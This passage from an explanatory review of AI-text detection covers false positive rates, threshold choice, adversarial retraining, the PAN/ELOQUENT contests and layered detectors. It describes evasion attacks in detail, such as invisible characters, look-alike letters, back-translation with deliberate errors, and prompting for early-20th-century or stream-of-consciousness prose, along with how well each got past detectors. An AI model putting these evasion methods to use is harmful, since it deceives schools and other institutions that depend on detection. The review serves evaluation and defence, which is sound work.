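| Binoculars | Paraphrase (RAID) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Average log-probability | Invisible characters (RAID) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
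| Average log-probability | Invisible characters (DetectRL) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 100% |
| RADAR | Translation and back (DetectRL) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |
| Binoculars | Synonyms (RAID) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Average log-probability | Translation and back (DetectRL) | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0% |

The apparent gains arose because the edit added the same new pattern to human and machine texts. Shill and Nandi measured each shift in units of the original gap between the average human and machine scores. Invisible characters moved the human average 2.3 units toward the machine side and the machine average 1.4 units in the same direction. If the human average starts at 0 and the machine average at 1, they end at 2.3 and 2.4, so the gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size. Compared with unedited human texts, which stay at 0, the edited machine texts look easier to detect than they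 did before the edit.

A change that improves a detector's score on untouched texts can also make it wrongly flag more altered human texts. Giving Fast-DetectGPT a larger scoring model raised its AUROC on untouched RAID texts from 0.83 to 0.85, but it also raised the share of human texts with invisible characters that the detector flagged from 2% to 99.9%.

The last two rows of the table show that one-sided tests can also exaggerate the damage. Average log-probability seems to fail completely on translated machine text when the human texts are untranslated, with an AUROC of 0.25. But it still ranks translated machine texts above translated human ones most of the time. For a school whose human essays are mostly untranslated, the one-sided figure is closer to how the detector would perform.

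Which comparison matters depends on how often innocent writers make the same edit. Hardly anyone fills an essay with invisible characters, so the 98% and 100% figures describe a rare case. Translation, paraphrasing and polishing are common. Binoculars flagged 14% of the DetectRL human texts that a language model had polished, the same share as for paraphrased RAID texts. If one innocent essay in ten had gone through such a tool, the overall FPR would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 14%, or 2.3%, more than twice the 1% the operator intended.

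*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the collection, made the reverse comparison. It scored altered human texts against untouched machine texts and concluded that attacks on human writing do little harm and may even improve detection. Some edits, such as swapping in synonyms, shift the scores of human texts further toward the human side, which widens the gap between them and the unedited machine texts. The improvement would disappear if the machine texts had the same edits.

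The labels in a test set can be wrong too. Shill and Nandi found that in one of DetectRL's ready-made test sets, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled human were machine-written. A perfect detector would get an AUROC of only about 0.83 on that set, because it would score the machine-labelled text higher in every pair with a real human text, but in only about half of the pairs with a mislabelled one. They therefore drew their own samples from the original records.

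### What counts as an innocent text?

The 14% figure for paraphrased texts is a false positive rate only if a human text still counts as human after a program has rewritten it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, count such texts as ones a detector should flag. They had four language models rewrite 1,800 human texts, and Binoculars flagged 15.1% of the results at a 1% false positive rate. It flagged 93.5% of the texts the models wrote themselves, and 83% after the models rewrote their own work. Perrone and Romano treat the 15.1% as a collapse in detection, while Shill and Nandi treat nearly the same percentage as a high rate of false accusations.

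Both readings are reasonable, because a journal may allow language polishing while a writing exam forbids it. But a detector can't satisfy both rules with one threshold, and a study's error rates are of little use to an institution with a different rule. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram, a commercial detector whose developers train it to avoid false positives, has a high FPR under some definitions of AI text.

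Ambiguous verdicts cause a smaller version of this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI had three models imitate the style of particular authors and ran the 297 passages they wrote through commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes returned "Mixed", meaning part human and part machine. Pangram's miss rate is 10.1% if those verdicts count as misses and 6.1% if they count as detections. GPTZero's rate changes from 10.8% to 8.8%.

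### Choosing a new threshold for every test

Suppose an edit raises every score by 0.25. In the earlier example of ten documents, a detector with a threshold of 0.60 would now flag three of the five human documents instead of one. A researcher who chose a new threshold of 0.85 for the edited documents would find the same errors as before and conclude that the edit does no harm. The operator, who doesn't know which documents have been edited, would still use 0.60.

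According to Shill and Nandi, Wu and colleagues chose a new threshold for each condition, using the test texts to find the one that maximised Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Because the threshold moved with the scores, these tests can't reveal a rise in false positives.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, also report results at thresholds that maximise J separately for each genre. They say they chose these thresholds to show every detector at its best. For Pangram, the thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A school could copy the method only if it already had labelled examples of each kind of text it receives.

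Mady and colleagues criticise this practice. They chose one threshold using their own validation texts and applied it unchanged to two other collections, where the detector averaged 93% balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of human-written texts it labels as human). For RAID, they followed the benchmark's official procedure, which sets a separate threshold for each subject area, so their 97% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate doesn't show how one fixed threshold would perform.

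A fixed threshold can also make a good detector look bad. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a RoBERTa classifier whose default threshold of 0.5 worked poorly on an unfamiliar collection. Its AUROC on that collection was 0.995, so a better threshold would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. A second version, trained on different data, had an AUROC of 0.806, and no threshold could have separated the groups that well. AUROC therefore helps show whether a poor result comes from the threshold or from the detector itself.

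Even a carefully set threshold can fail for one group of texts. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

### Counting an attack's successes

Papers on attacks often report a success rate, the share of machine texts that the detector doesn't flag after the attack. This includes texts that the detector had already missed. In Ranganath and Ramesh's tests, the average rate was already 55% for untouched texts, and plain paraphrasing raised it to 72%. Detection therefore fell from 45% to 28%, which means that paraphrasing hid a net 37% of the texts that the detectors would otherwise have caught. The same correction lowers StealthRL's figure only from 98% to 95%, so the usual measure overstates the effect of weak attacks most.

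Li and colleagues count a success only when the detector had classified the text correctly before the attack. This avoids crediting the attack with texts the detector had already missed, but it ignores texts the detector catches only after the attack. If a detector catches 20 of 100 machine texts, and an attack hides 10 of those but exposes 15 others, the success rate is 50% even though the detector now catches 25. Paraphrasing also made machine texts easier overall for Binoculars to detect on DetectRL. Reporting the detection rate before and after the attack avoids both problems.

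An average over several attacks can hide a near-complete failure against one of them. One version of Mady and colleagues' detector caught 11% of texts with look-alike letters and 1% of texts with zero-width spaces. If it caught 97% of texts under each of ten other attacks, its average would still be 82%. An attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

### Checking that the meaning survived

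Researchers usually use embedding similarity to check whether a rewrite has kept its meaning. StealthRL's rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.901 to their originals, which would pass the 0.90 minimum that Ranganath and Ramesh set for one of the other attacks. Ranganath and Ramesh also ran an entailment test, in which a language model estimated the probability that each text implied the other, and they kept the lower of the two probabilities. StealthRL's rewrites averaged only 0.316 on this test.

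| Text | Embedding similarity | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 0.974 | 0.967 |
| AuthorMist | 0.958 | 0.829 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.923 | 0.847 |
| StealthRL | 0.901 | 0.316 |

Testing whether the original implies the rewrite catches invented details, and testing whether the rewrite implies the original catches dropped ones. For example, "The council rejected the plan on Tuesday" implies "The council rejected the plan", but the shorter sentence doesn't imply the longer one because it leaves out the day. Embeddings are much less sensitive to such changes.

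The 0.901 is also suspect because StealthRL's training rewarded the same kind of embedding similarity that the researchers later measured, so the model could learn rewrites that kept the score high while losing meaning. Training didn't reward doing well on the entailment test, but that test has faults too. A single changed detail can give a text of several hundred words a low score, so 0.316 doesn't mean that two thirds of the content was lost. The paper's example rewrites are fluent and keep most of the original meaning, though the low averages suggest that many others were worse.

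The choice of minimum similarity can also determine which attack ranks first. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces DEPO, which had the highest success rate (72.5%) among attacks with a BERTScore of at least 0.85. BERTScore compares two texts token by token using embeddings. An attack trained only for evasion succeeded 89.5% of the time but fell below that minimum. DEPO scored 0.857, so a minimum of 0.86 would have excluded it too, along with plain paraphrasing, which scored 0.854.

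A BERTScore minimum of 0.85 also doesn't mean the same thing in every study. AuthorMist and detector-guided paraphrasing scored below it in the DEPO tests, but Ranganath and Ramesh measured 0.902 and 0.934 for their versions of these attacks. They measured 0.868 even for StealthRL, which had a poor entailment score. The studies used different texts, different models behind the attacks and perhaps different BERTScore settings, so a minimum from one study can't simply be applied to another.

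### Language models as judges

Paying people to rate thousands of rewrites is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. Ranganath and Ramesh used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to rate 500 rewrites from each attack on a scale of 1 to 5, for quality and for similarity of meaning. StealthRL scored 2.5 for quality and 2.6 for similarity, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 for plain paraphrases.

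The judge had instructions to score quality strictly and penalise "detector-evasion artifacts", but to score meaning generously and prefer a 4 or 5 if the core of the text survived. StealthRL's 2.6 for meaning is therefore worse than it looks, and it isn't comparable with the 2.5 for quality. The judge didn't rate the original texts, so nobody knows how far below 5 they would have scored.

A model judge also processes text differently from a human reader. It gave texts with look-alike letters only 2.0 for quality and 2.9 for meaning, presumably because it reads character codes rather than shapes. These low scores would matter to an attacker if an automatic grader, rather than a teacher, marks the essay.

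Ratings from different judges are hard to compare. GPT-4o gave the plain and guided paraphrases in Cheng and colleagues' study about 4.75 and 4.5, while gpt-5-nano gave those in Ranganath and Ramesh's study 3.78 and 3.77. In both studies, detector guidance reduced quality only slightly compared with plain paraphrasing. This comparison within each study is more reliable than the ratings themselves.

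Even within one study, a rating may change from one test to another. In a trial on a smaller set of texts, the training setting that Ranganath and Ramesh selected for StealthRL scored 4.1 for quality and 0.973 for embedding similarity. In the final test, those scores fell to 2.5 and 0.901. Picking the best of a few runs tends to produce optimistic results, but a drop this large suggests that something else differed too.

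### How many flagged essays are machine-written?

A teacher can't work out how likely it is that a machine wrote a flagged essay from the detection rate and the FPR alone, because that likelihood also depends on how common machine-written essays are.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector has an FPR of 1%. It wrongly flags nine of the 900 human essays. At a detection rate of 74%, which Binoculars had on untouched RAID texts, it also flags 74 machine-written essays. At a detection rate of 2.4%, the average of four detectors against StealthRL, it flags two or three.

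| Detection rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 74 | 9 | 89% |
| 2.4% | 2.4 | 9 | 21% |

The attack leaves the number of false accusations unchanged but removes nearly all the correct ones, so about four flags in five now fall on innocent students. The absence of a flag tells the teacher nothing either. Of the 989 unflagged essays, 9.9% are machine-written, almost the same as the 10% in the whole pile. (The two detection rates come from different detectors and texts, so the table doesn't describe one detector before and after an attack.)

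Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, makes the failure hard to see. It falls only from 96.5% to 89.3%, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

Even without an attack, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the proportion of machine essays. If only ten of the 1,000 were machine-written, a detector with a 74% detection rate would flag seven of them and ten human essays, so most flags would be wrong. Benchmarks often contain far more machine text. The unfamiliar collection in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* had three machine texts for every human one, and in such a mixture more than 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

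False accusations also increase when people run their own writing through a paraphraser. If 90 of the 900 human writers had done so and Binoculars flagged 14% of those 90 essays, the number of innocent students flagged would rise from nine to about 21. The share of flags that were correct would then fall from 89% to 78%, even if the machine-written essays stayed the same.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that a low error rate can still produce many false accusations when a detector checks many essays. The plagiarism-checking company Turnitin states that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of documents and fewer than 4% of sentences. At just under 1%, it would wrongly flag nearly 10,000 of every million human-written essays. At 4%, it would flag an average of two sentences in a human-written essay of 50 sentences.

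### Policy caps and other reporting rules

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution begin with a policy cap, the highest FPR it will accept. For each detector, they find a threshold that keeps the FPR within the cap and then compare the miss rates. This allows detectors with different scoring scales to be compared, and the institution doesn't have to guess what a score of 0.7 means. An operator who worries more about missed texts can cap the miss rate instead and compare FPRs.

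The choice of cap on the false positive rate can reverse a ranking. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 3% of machine texts, depending on the generator, and did better than Originality.ai on three of the four generators. With a cap of 0.5%, it missed every machine text. GPTZero had flagged 0.71% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those texts evidently had scores near the maximum, and it could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

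Testing a cap also requires enough human texts. Jabarian and Imas had 1,992, so their strictest cap, 0.01%, allowed only a fifth of a false positive. Three of their four detectors had exactly one false positive, a rate of 0.05%, which is five times the cap. Showing with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent human texts with no false positives, compared with about 300 for a cap of 1%. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to report the errors. Checking the threshold on separate human texts, as Shill and Nandi did, is a fairer test of whether a detector will stay within its cap.

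Shill and Nandi recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, with a confidence interval, alongside the share of altered human texts that the detector flags. They also recommend separating results by detector type and text length, listing the generators, and stating whether the researchers cleaned the texts first. Studies of attacks should report the detection rate on untouched texts alongside the success rate, and support any similarity score with at least one independent check of meaning.

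A cap on the overall false positive rate doesn't protect every group of writers, so separate results for each group matter. Epoch AI found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages of human fiction (nearly 10%), but only three of 330 blog and scientific passages. Its overall rate of about 4% would still satisfy a 5% cap.

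## Does retraining a detector on known attacks end the contest?

An operator who learns of a new attack can run it, label the results as machine text and add them to the detector's training data. The MASH experiments showed that this can stop the attack almost completely, but can also make the detector somewhat less accurate on unaltered texts. The attacker can then look for a different attack. Retraining ends the contest only if attackers run out of useful ways of writing that the training data doesn't cover.

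### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training automates this exchange. Developers start with a collection of human texts, a collection of machine texts, a paraphrasing model and a classifier, and repeat three steps:

1. The paraphrasing model rewrites the machine texts, and the classifier scores the results.
2. The developers adjust the paraphrasing model so that it becomes more likely to produce the rewrites that got human-like scores.
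3. They adjust the classifier to give high scores to the original machine texts and the rewrites, and low scores to the human texts.

Let D(x) be the probability, according to the classifier, that a machine wrote text x. In the third step, the developers reduce a total penalty of this form:

average of −log(1 − D) over human texts + λ × (average of −log D over machine texts + average of −log D over rewrites)

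Suppose the classifier gives a machine text a score of 0.9 and its rewrite a score of 0.2. The penalties are −log 0.9, or about 0.11, and −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The missed rewrite counts about 15 times as much, so retraining adjusts the classifier mainly to correct its misses. The human texts keep the classifier from flagging everything. Raising λ increases the penalty for misses relative to the penalty for false accusations.

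RADAR, the 2023 detector used in several of the earlier tests, was trained this way. That may explain why it detected translated machine texts much better than Binoculars did, and why it wrongly flagged so many translated human texts. A classifier trained on rewritten machine texts but no rewritten human ones can reduce its penalty by learning to flag signs of rewriting, whoever wrote the original.

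RADAR's training also covers only what its paraphrasing model can produce. Paraphrasing doesn't normally involve using look-alike letters or invisible characters, which helps explain why those edits defeated RADAR.

### Builders against attackers, 2024 and 2025

Since 2024, two groups of organisers at the European CLEF conference, PAN and ELOQUENT, have jointly run a public contest that doesn't restrict attackers to one paraphrasing model. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes the contest as the successor to a long series of tasks on authorship verification. Teams at PAN build detectors, and teams at ELOQUENT try to generate texts that get past them. The ELOQUENT organisers choose human texts, have ChatGPT summarise them and give the attackers only the summaries. Each attacker generates a text of about 500 words from each summary. PAN teams submit their detectors as sealed programs, which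 they can't adjust after seeing the attacks.

The 2024 task was easy. Each detector received two texts, one human and one machine-written, and had to pick the human one. This removes the problem of setting a threshold, because the detector only has to give the machine text the higher score. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*, report that the best of 30 teams scored 0.995 on unaltered texts and 0.924 across all 70 versions of the test. (The score is the average of five measures, including AUROC and a form of accuracy, with a deduction for uneven results.)

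Only three teams took part as attackers that year, and their texts were easier to detect than some of those the organisers altered themselves. The hardest of the organisers' changes was cutting texts to 35 words, followed by replacing 15% of the characters with look-alikes. Detectors that did well on unaltered texts often did much worse on the others. The team in second place on the unaltered texts came 14th overall, although the organisers had to estimate its score on short texts because its program failed to run on them.

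In 2025 the organisers switched to single texts. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a top score of 0.989 among 24 teams. Most teams did not beat a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which scored 0.922. Five teams submitted attacks. The table gives the share of machine texts missed, averaged over all the detectors in the contest.

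| Attack | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Translation into Hindi and back, second version | 63% |
| Translation through other languages | 61% |
| Text from GPT-2, a model from 2019 | 47% |
| Look-alike letters | 43% |
| Translation into Hindi and back, first version | 28% |
| Instructions to write in an "ADHD" style | 14% |
| Instructions to write as a particular persona | 8% |

The top detector could score 0.99 despite the 63% miss rate because the miss rate is an average across all the competing detectors. Most detectors scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the ELOQUENT texts, but the winning detector, built by Macko and colleagues, also did well on them. Its training explains at least part of this. The team put look-alike letters into some of the training texts, so the training covered one of the attacks. They also chose among versions of the detector by testing them on 2,000 texts from 18 other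 collections in seven languages, which favoured a version that handled unfamiliar writing well.

The PAN organisers tested seven further disguises of their own. Only DIPPER's paraphrases affected the winning detector, which missed 42% of them. This weakness may matter little in practice, because many of those paraphrases were too garbled for most people to hand in. They contained long strings of spaces and punctuation marks, and some broke down into apparently random tokens.

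One result suggests that ordinary training can make detectors more likely to miss unfamiliar kinds of machine-written text. Asking a model to write like a seven-year-old hid its texts from the ten best detectors more often than from the full set of detectors. Unusual word order and paraphrasing with DIPPER had the same effect. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that the better detectors were overfitted to the kinds of text in the training data.

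### Retraining on the 2025 attacks

In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney tested whether the most successful attacks of 2025 would still evade detectors after retraining. They recreated the winning attack, which translated a text literally into Hindi and then back into English with an instruction to be imperfect. For one of their four generators, Qwen3.6, they used Chinese instead of Hindi. They also generated plain texts, texts with only the translation, texts with only the imperfections, and texts translated through nine languages. These five kinds of text, across four generators and 66 topics, came to 1,320 machine texts.

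They first trained a RoBERTa classifier on the PAN 2025 data alone. It separated human and machine texts in PAN's validation set almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9994. They then trained a larger RoBERTa model on their own machine texts and PAN's human texts. To keep the test fair, they trained several versions, each with one group of genres left out of the training data, and scored every text with a version that hadn't seen its group. The table gives each classifier's miss rate (called the fool rate in the paper) on the winning attack.

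| Generator | Trained on PAN 2025 data | Retrained on the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 57% | 1.4% |

Each detector in another set was trained with one attack left out. On 20 topics reserved for later tests, the detector trained without the winning attack missed only 1.5% of Claude's texts. That attack combined translation with deliberate imperfection, and training on each separately was enough for the detector to recognise the two together. Retraining can therefore counter an attack the operator has not yet seen, provided the attack combines parts the operator already knows.

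But the retrained detector seems to have done much worse on plain machine text than on disguised text. Galat and Rizoiu report that its miss rate for Claude was 71 percentage points lower with the attack than without it. Adding that to the 2.5% miss rate with the attack gives about 74% for plain text. The same calculation gives 53% for GPT-5.4, 77% for Gemini and 51% for Qwen. Galat and Rizoiu interpret this difference as the attack defeating itself. But if the figures are right, an attacker could evade the retrained detector more often by leaving the text undisguised.

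These high miss rates on plain machine text may not be right. They would be surprising, since a fifth of the machine texts in training were plain. The paper's figures for the original classifier also conflict. It reportedly gave plain Claude texts an average score of about 1.00, but the miss rates imply that it classified 28% of them as human. Still, some damage to ordinary detection would be consistent with the MASH result. A test of a retrained detector should always include plain machine text.

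### Prose from another century

Galat and Rizoiu then looked for attacks that retraining hadn't covered. They asked Claude to write in the style of an early 20th-century English novel. In a stronger version, Claude first wrote a paragraph of about 120 words in that style on a related subject, then used it as a model for the full text. The procedure required two requests per topic and no access to the detector.

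The detector that had caught nearly all of the 2025 attack missed 79.8% of these texts. The researchers predicted that adding genuine old prose to the detector's human training texts would cut the miss rate to 20% or less. They added about 1,000 passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, bringing old prose to about 40% of the human texts. The miss rate rose to 84.6%.

| Claude's text | Retrained detector's miss rate | Miss rate after adding old prose |
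|---|---|---|
| Old style, modelled on Claude's own paragraph | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Old style, modelled on a real old paragraph | 73.0% | 77.8% |
| Old style, from instructions alone | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| Imitation of W. G. Sebald | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Imitation of Jorge Luis Borges | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Imitation of human texts from the detector's training data | 0.6% | 0% |
| Winning attack of 2025 | 1.5% | 0% |

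All these tests used the same 20 topics, so the figures are uncertain. If each topic counted as one independent trial, 16 misses out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92% for the miss rate. The rise from 79.8% to 84.6% is no evidence that the added prose did harm. But the remedy failed, because the whole interval is far above the 20% miss rate the researchers had predicted.

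The researchers built both the attacks and the retrained detectors. A company with more data and a larger model might have produced a stronger defence. On the other hand, the retrained detector flagged up to 4% of PAN's human texts. A school that wanted a 1% false positive rate would have to raise the threshold and would then miss more machine texts.

The old style didn't obviously make the writing worse. Language models acting as judges gave plain Claude texts an average probability of 0.54 of being human-written, and texts modelled on Claude's own paragraph 0.535. The winning attack of 2025 scored 0.30. But the judges didn't have to decide whether the style suited an assignment. A teacher would probably notice an essay on renewable energy written in the prose of 1910, even if every sentence was fluent. Old-fashioned prose stands out much less in the contest, because many of its source texts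 are old books.

### Why more human examples didn't help

The added passages gave the detector more examples of old prose by people, but none of old-style prose by machines. Suppose a training set has 500 old-fashioned human texts, 1,000 modern human texts and 1,500 modern machine texts. A detector can classify every old-fashioned text in it correctly by treating the style as proof of human authorship. Adding another 1,000 old human texts only strengthens that rule. If the operator instead adds 500 old-style machine texts, half of the old-fashioned texts are now machine-written, so the detector can no longer rely on the style and has to find another difference.

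Galat and Rizoiu explain the failure similarly. They also argue that the old style worked because it lay outside the detector's training data, but the makeup of the PAN data suggests this is only partly true. In the 2025 training set, 7,300 of the 9,101 human texts came from 19th-century fiction, and PAN's organisers balanced these with 7,397 machine-written imitations. Galat and Rizoiu took their human texts from this set but replaced the machine texts with their own, which probably contained far fewer imitations of old fiction. Their detector may have learned to associate old prose with human authors even before they added more of it.

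Their original classifier, trained on both halves of the PAN data, fits this explanation. It missed 15% of the old-style texts written from instructions alone, while the retrained detector missed 64%. Retraining had fixed one weakness but apparently created this one. The original classifier still missed 57% of the texts modelled on Claude's own paragraph, so training on PAN's imitations hadn't fully prepared it for stronger ones.

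The researchers didn't test the more promising remedy, which is to train the detector on correctly labelled old-style machine texts. This would probably help, since labelled examples worked so well against the 2025 attack, but the operator would still have to know which style to add.

A second style also got past the detector trained with the added old prose. In it, a named witness, such as a court lady or an apprentice, tells everything in a stream of consciousness, with at most three full stops in about 500 words. The detector missed 65% of 300 such texts, whereas it had missed only 9% of stream-of-consciousness texts without the narrator. But it caught all 14 texts on one topic, an essay in music criticism, apparently because the argument was still recognisable under the narrative. This attack would be of little use to a student who has to write an argumentative essay.

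The Borges imitation failed to evade the detector, so unusual writing isn't enough. The researchers had expected close imitations of the human training texts to evade it at least 85% of the time. Claude received five human passages for each topic and could imitate their vocabulary and mistakes, but the detector still recognised the result almost every time. Attackers have to search for a style that works, because good intuitions about detectors don't reliably lead to one.

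### Why validation scores miss the gap

An operator can't discover such a gap by testing the retrained detector on more texts of the same kinds. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) gives an example from another PAN task, in which programs had to decide whether a person or a machine had written the solution to a problem. All the training problems were mathematical, but 84% of the test problems came from business, finance, coding and other fields.

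In training, 93.6% of the machine solutions contained the heading "Final Answer", which made it an excellent clue. None of the test solutions contained it. Condrey's first classifier scored 0.97 on held-out training problems and 0.69 on the test. (The score is macro F1, which combines the rates of misses and false alarms for each class and averages the two classes.)

Condrey proposes checking whether a clue occurs in the new texts before relying on it. The heading does not, while vocabulary measures, such as the share of words used only once, can be calculated for any text. But a clue found in every text may still indicate different things in different texts. After Condrey removed the useless clues and added seven vocabulary measures, the score on held-out training problems rose by 0.172, while the test score rose by only 0.009.

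Old-fashioned style is a worse problem for a detector than a missing "Final Answer" heading. The missing heading only removes a piece of evidence, but a detector that has learned to associate old prose with people will treat the style as strong evidence that a person wrote the machine-generated text.

### The 2026 contest

According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the organisers made the generators' task harder for the third round by telling the language models to imitate a particular human author. They also warned detector builders to expect new models and unknown methods of disguising text in the test.

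The best detectors still did very well. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports a second-place score of 0.974, so the winner scored at least that. Thorat used varied training data instead of training against one attacking model. The three collections included text from recent models, rewritten human texts and texts by models playing a role. Five small classifiers first voted on which examples to keep. A classifier could vote to reject a text if it was confident about the author but wrong, which often indicates a mislabelled or odd example. About 1.17 million texts remained.

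The result also depended on the choice of model, not just the training data. A different language model that Thorat trained on the same texts scored only 0.882 in the contest, although it had done well on Thorat's own calibration texts. The basic version of the better model scored 0.96, and correcting its probabilities raised this to 0.974.

Condrey's detector came seventh. The same program scored 0.979 on the 2025 test and 0.891 on the 2026 test. Better evasion may explain some of that drop, but the texts and generators also changed. Whatever the cause, an operator who bought the program because of its 2025 score would have overestimated its performance on the 2026 test.

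The results in the attackers' ranking are more complicated than those of the UTS experiments. Lower scores mean more success for the attacker, and they can't be compared with the 2025 miss rates. The descriptions of the third and ninth entries below are inferred from their names.

| Rank | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UTS texts, mostly stream of consciousness with a narrator | 0.144 |
| 3 | Apparently the winning attack of 2025 | 0.197 |
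| 6 | DArgk, a generator trained against one detector | 0.320 |
| 9 | Apparently old style modelled on Claude's own paragraph | 0.499 |

If the names mean what they seem to, the attack that retraining had stopped in the laboratory did much better in the contest than the one it hadn't stopped, probably because the contest's detectors were trained differently. Many builders probably used PAN's data, which includes machine-written imitations of old fiction, but hadn't retrained on the Hindi translations. An attacker who faces many operators can succeed with an old attack long after someone has shown how to stop it, because a remedy protects only the operators who apply it.

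The winning entry also benefited from selection. For each topic, Galat and Rizoiu ran several candidate texts through eight detectors and judges and submitted the one with the best worst-case result. This favours texts that fool many kinds of detector, including ones the attacker has never seen.

*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* took the opposite approach and trained a generator against a single detector, a smaller imitation of the 2025 winner. The generator produced up to ten versions of each text and stopped when one scored below 0.2. It evaded the imitation on 65 of 66 topics, compared with one for the untrained model. Limited to one version per topic, it succeeded on 39. It was much less successful against the official detectors, and the entry came sixth.

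As the generator learned to evade the imitation detector, its texts shrank from an average of 551 words to 374, with a smaller vocabulary and more repeated phrases. It had learned to exploit one detector's weaknesses rather than to write like a person, which helps explain the poor transfer. Attackers who train against a fixed detector thus have the same difficulty as detector builders who train against a fixed attack.

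### Commercial detectors and humanizers

Detector companies can buy humanizer output and retrain on it, and humanizer companies can test their rewrites on the detectors. Neither side has to publish what it did or when, so it is hard to tell why the two studies of one company's humanizers, mentioned earlier, disagreed so sharply.

Even training on many labelled examples of humanizer output may not end the contest. In a second PAN task in 2025, the organisers provided 91,232 training examples of machine texts that a program had rewritten to seem human. Teams had to distinguish these from five other categories, including fully human texts and human texts that a machine had polished. The best of the 21 teams reached an F1 score of only 0.65. That score covers all six categories, so it doesn't measure the detection of humanized text alone, but it indicates that different combinations of human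 and machine writing are hard to tell apart.

Retraining works best against attacks that leave traces honest writers rarely produce, such as Cyrillic letters inside English words or the combination of literal translation and deliberate mistakes. It can also work against a new style, once the operator has machine-written examples of it. The most persistent difficulty arises when honest writers use the same translation program, polishing tool or old-fashioned style. The detector then needs human examples as well, or it will learn to flag their work as machine-written. If little distinguishes the human examples from the machine-written ones, more training can't make the detector separate them reliably.

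## When should several detection layers do better than one?

An operator who can't train one detector to recognise every attack can add another that looks for something else. Each detection method that contributes to the final verdict is a layer. A second layer is useful if it catches documents that the first one misses without adding too many false accusations.

### Combining two verdicts

Suppose two layers each miss 30% of machine texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one layer doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

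Under the "any" rule, the operator flags a text if either layer flags it. A machine text is missed only if both layers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But a human text avoids a flag only if both layers pass it, so the false positive rate (FPR) rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

Under the "all" rule, the operator flags a text only if both layers do. This catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of machine texts, but wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000 (0.01%). It can also save computing when the second layer needs more compute than the first, because the second layer reads only the texts the first has flagged.

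The operator can also ignore the separate verdicts and feed the scores to a final model, which may be a weighted average with its own threshold or a classifier trained on labelled examples.

### When both layers miss the same texts

If the texts that get past one layer tend to get past the other, the "any" rule misses more than 9%. The correlation r between two yes-or-no outcomes measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 when two layers with equal miss rates miss exactly the same texts. For miss rates m1 and m2,

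joint misses = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

With both miss rates at 0.3, the square root is 0.21, so r = 0.5 gives 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%. The "any" rule then misses more than twice as many texts as it would if the layers were independent. The "all" rule benefits, catching 59.5% instead of 49%, because the two layers agree more often. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study of the filters around chatbots, points out that the formula is exact for two layers that read the same document.

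The effect grows with the number of layers. At r = 0.5, the second layer misses 65% of the texts that got past the first, instead of 30%. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), a computer security paper, models dependence by applying the same factor at every further layer. The table uses this method for the "any" rule, with false flags treated as independent.

| Layers | Missed, independent | Missed, dependent | Human texts flagged |
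|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.6% | 9.6% |

With ten layers, dependence between them raises the miss rate about a thousandfold. Lohn concludes that dependence weakens a defence most when it has many weak layers and least when it has a few strong ones.

### Keeping false accusations at 1%

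The "any" rule's 9% miss rate isn't directly comparable with the single layer's 30%, because the rule also produces twice as many false accusations. To keep the combined FPR at 1%, the operator has to tighten each layer to an FPR of about 0.5%, and each layer then misses more machine texts.

How many more depends on the scores. The next table assumes that the layers are independent and that each layer's scores follow bell curves of equal width for human and machine texts.

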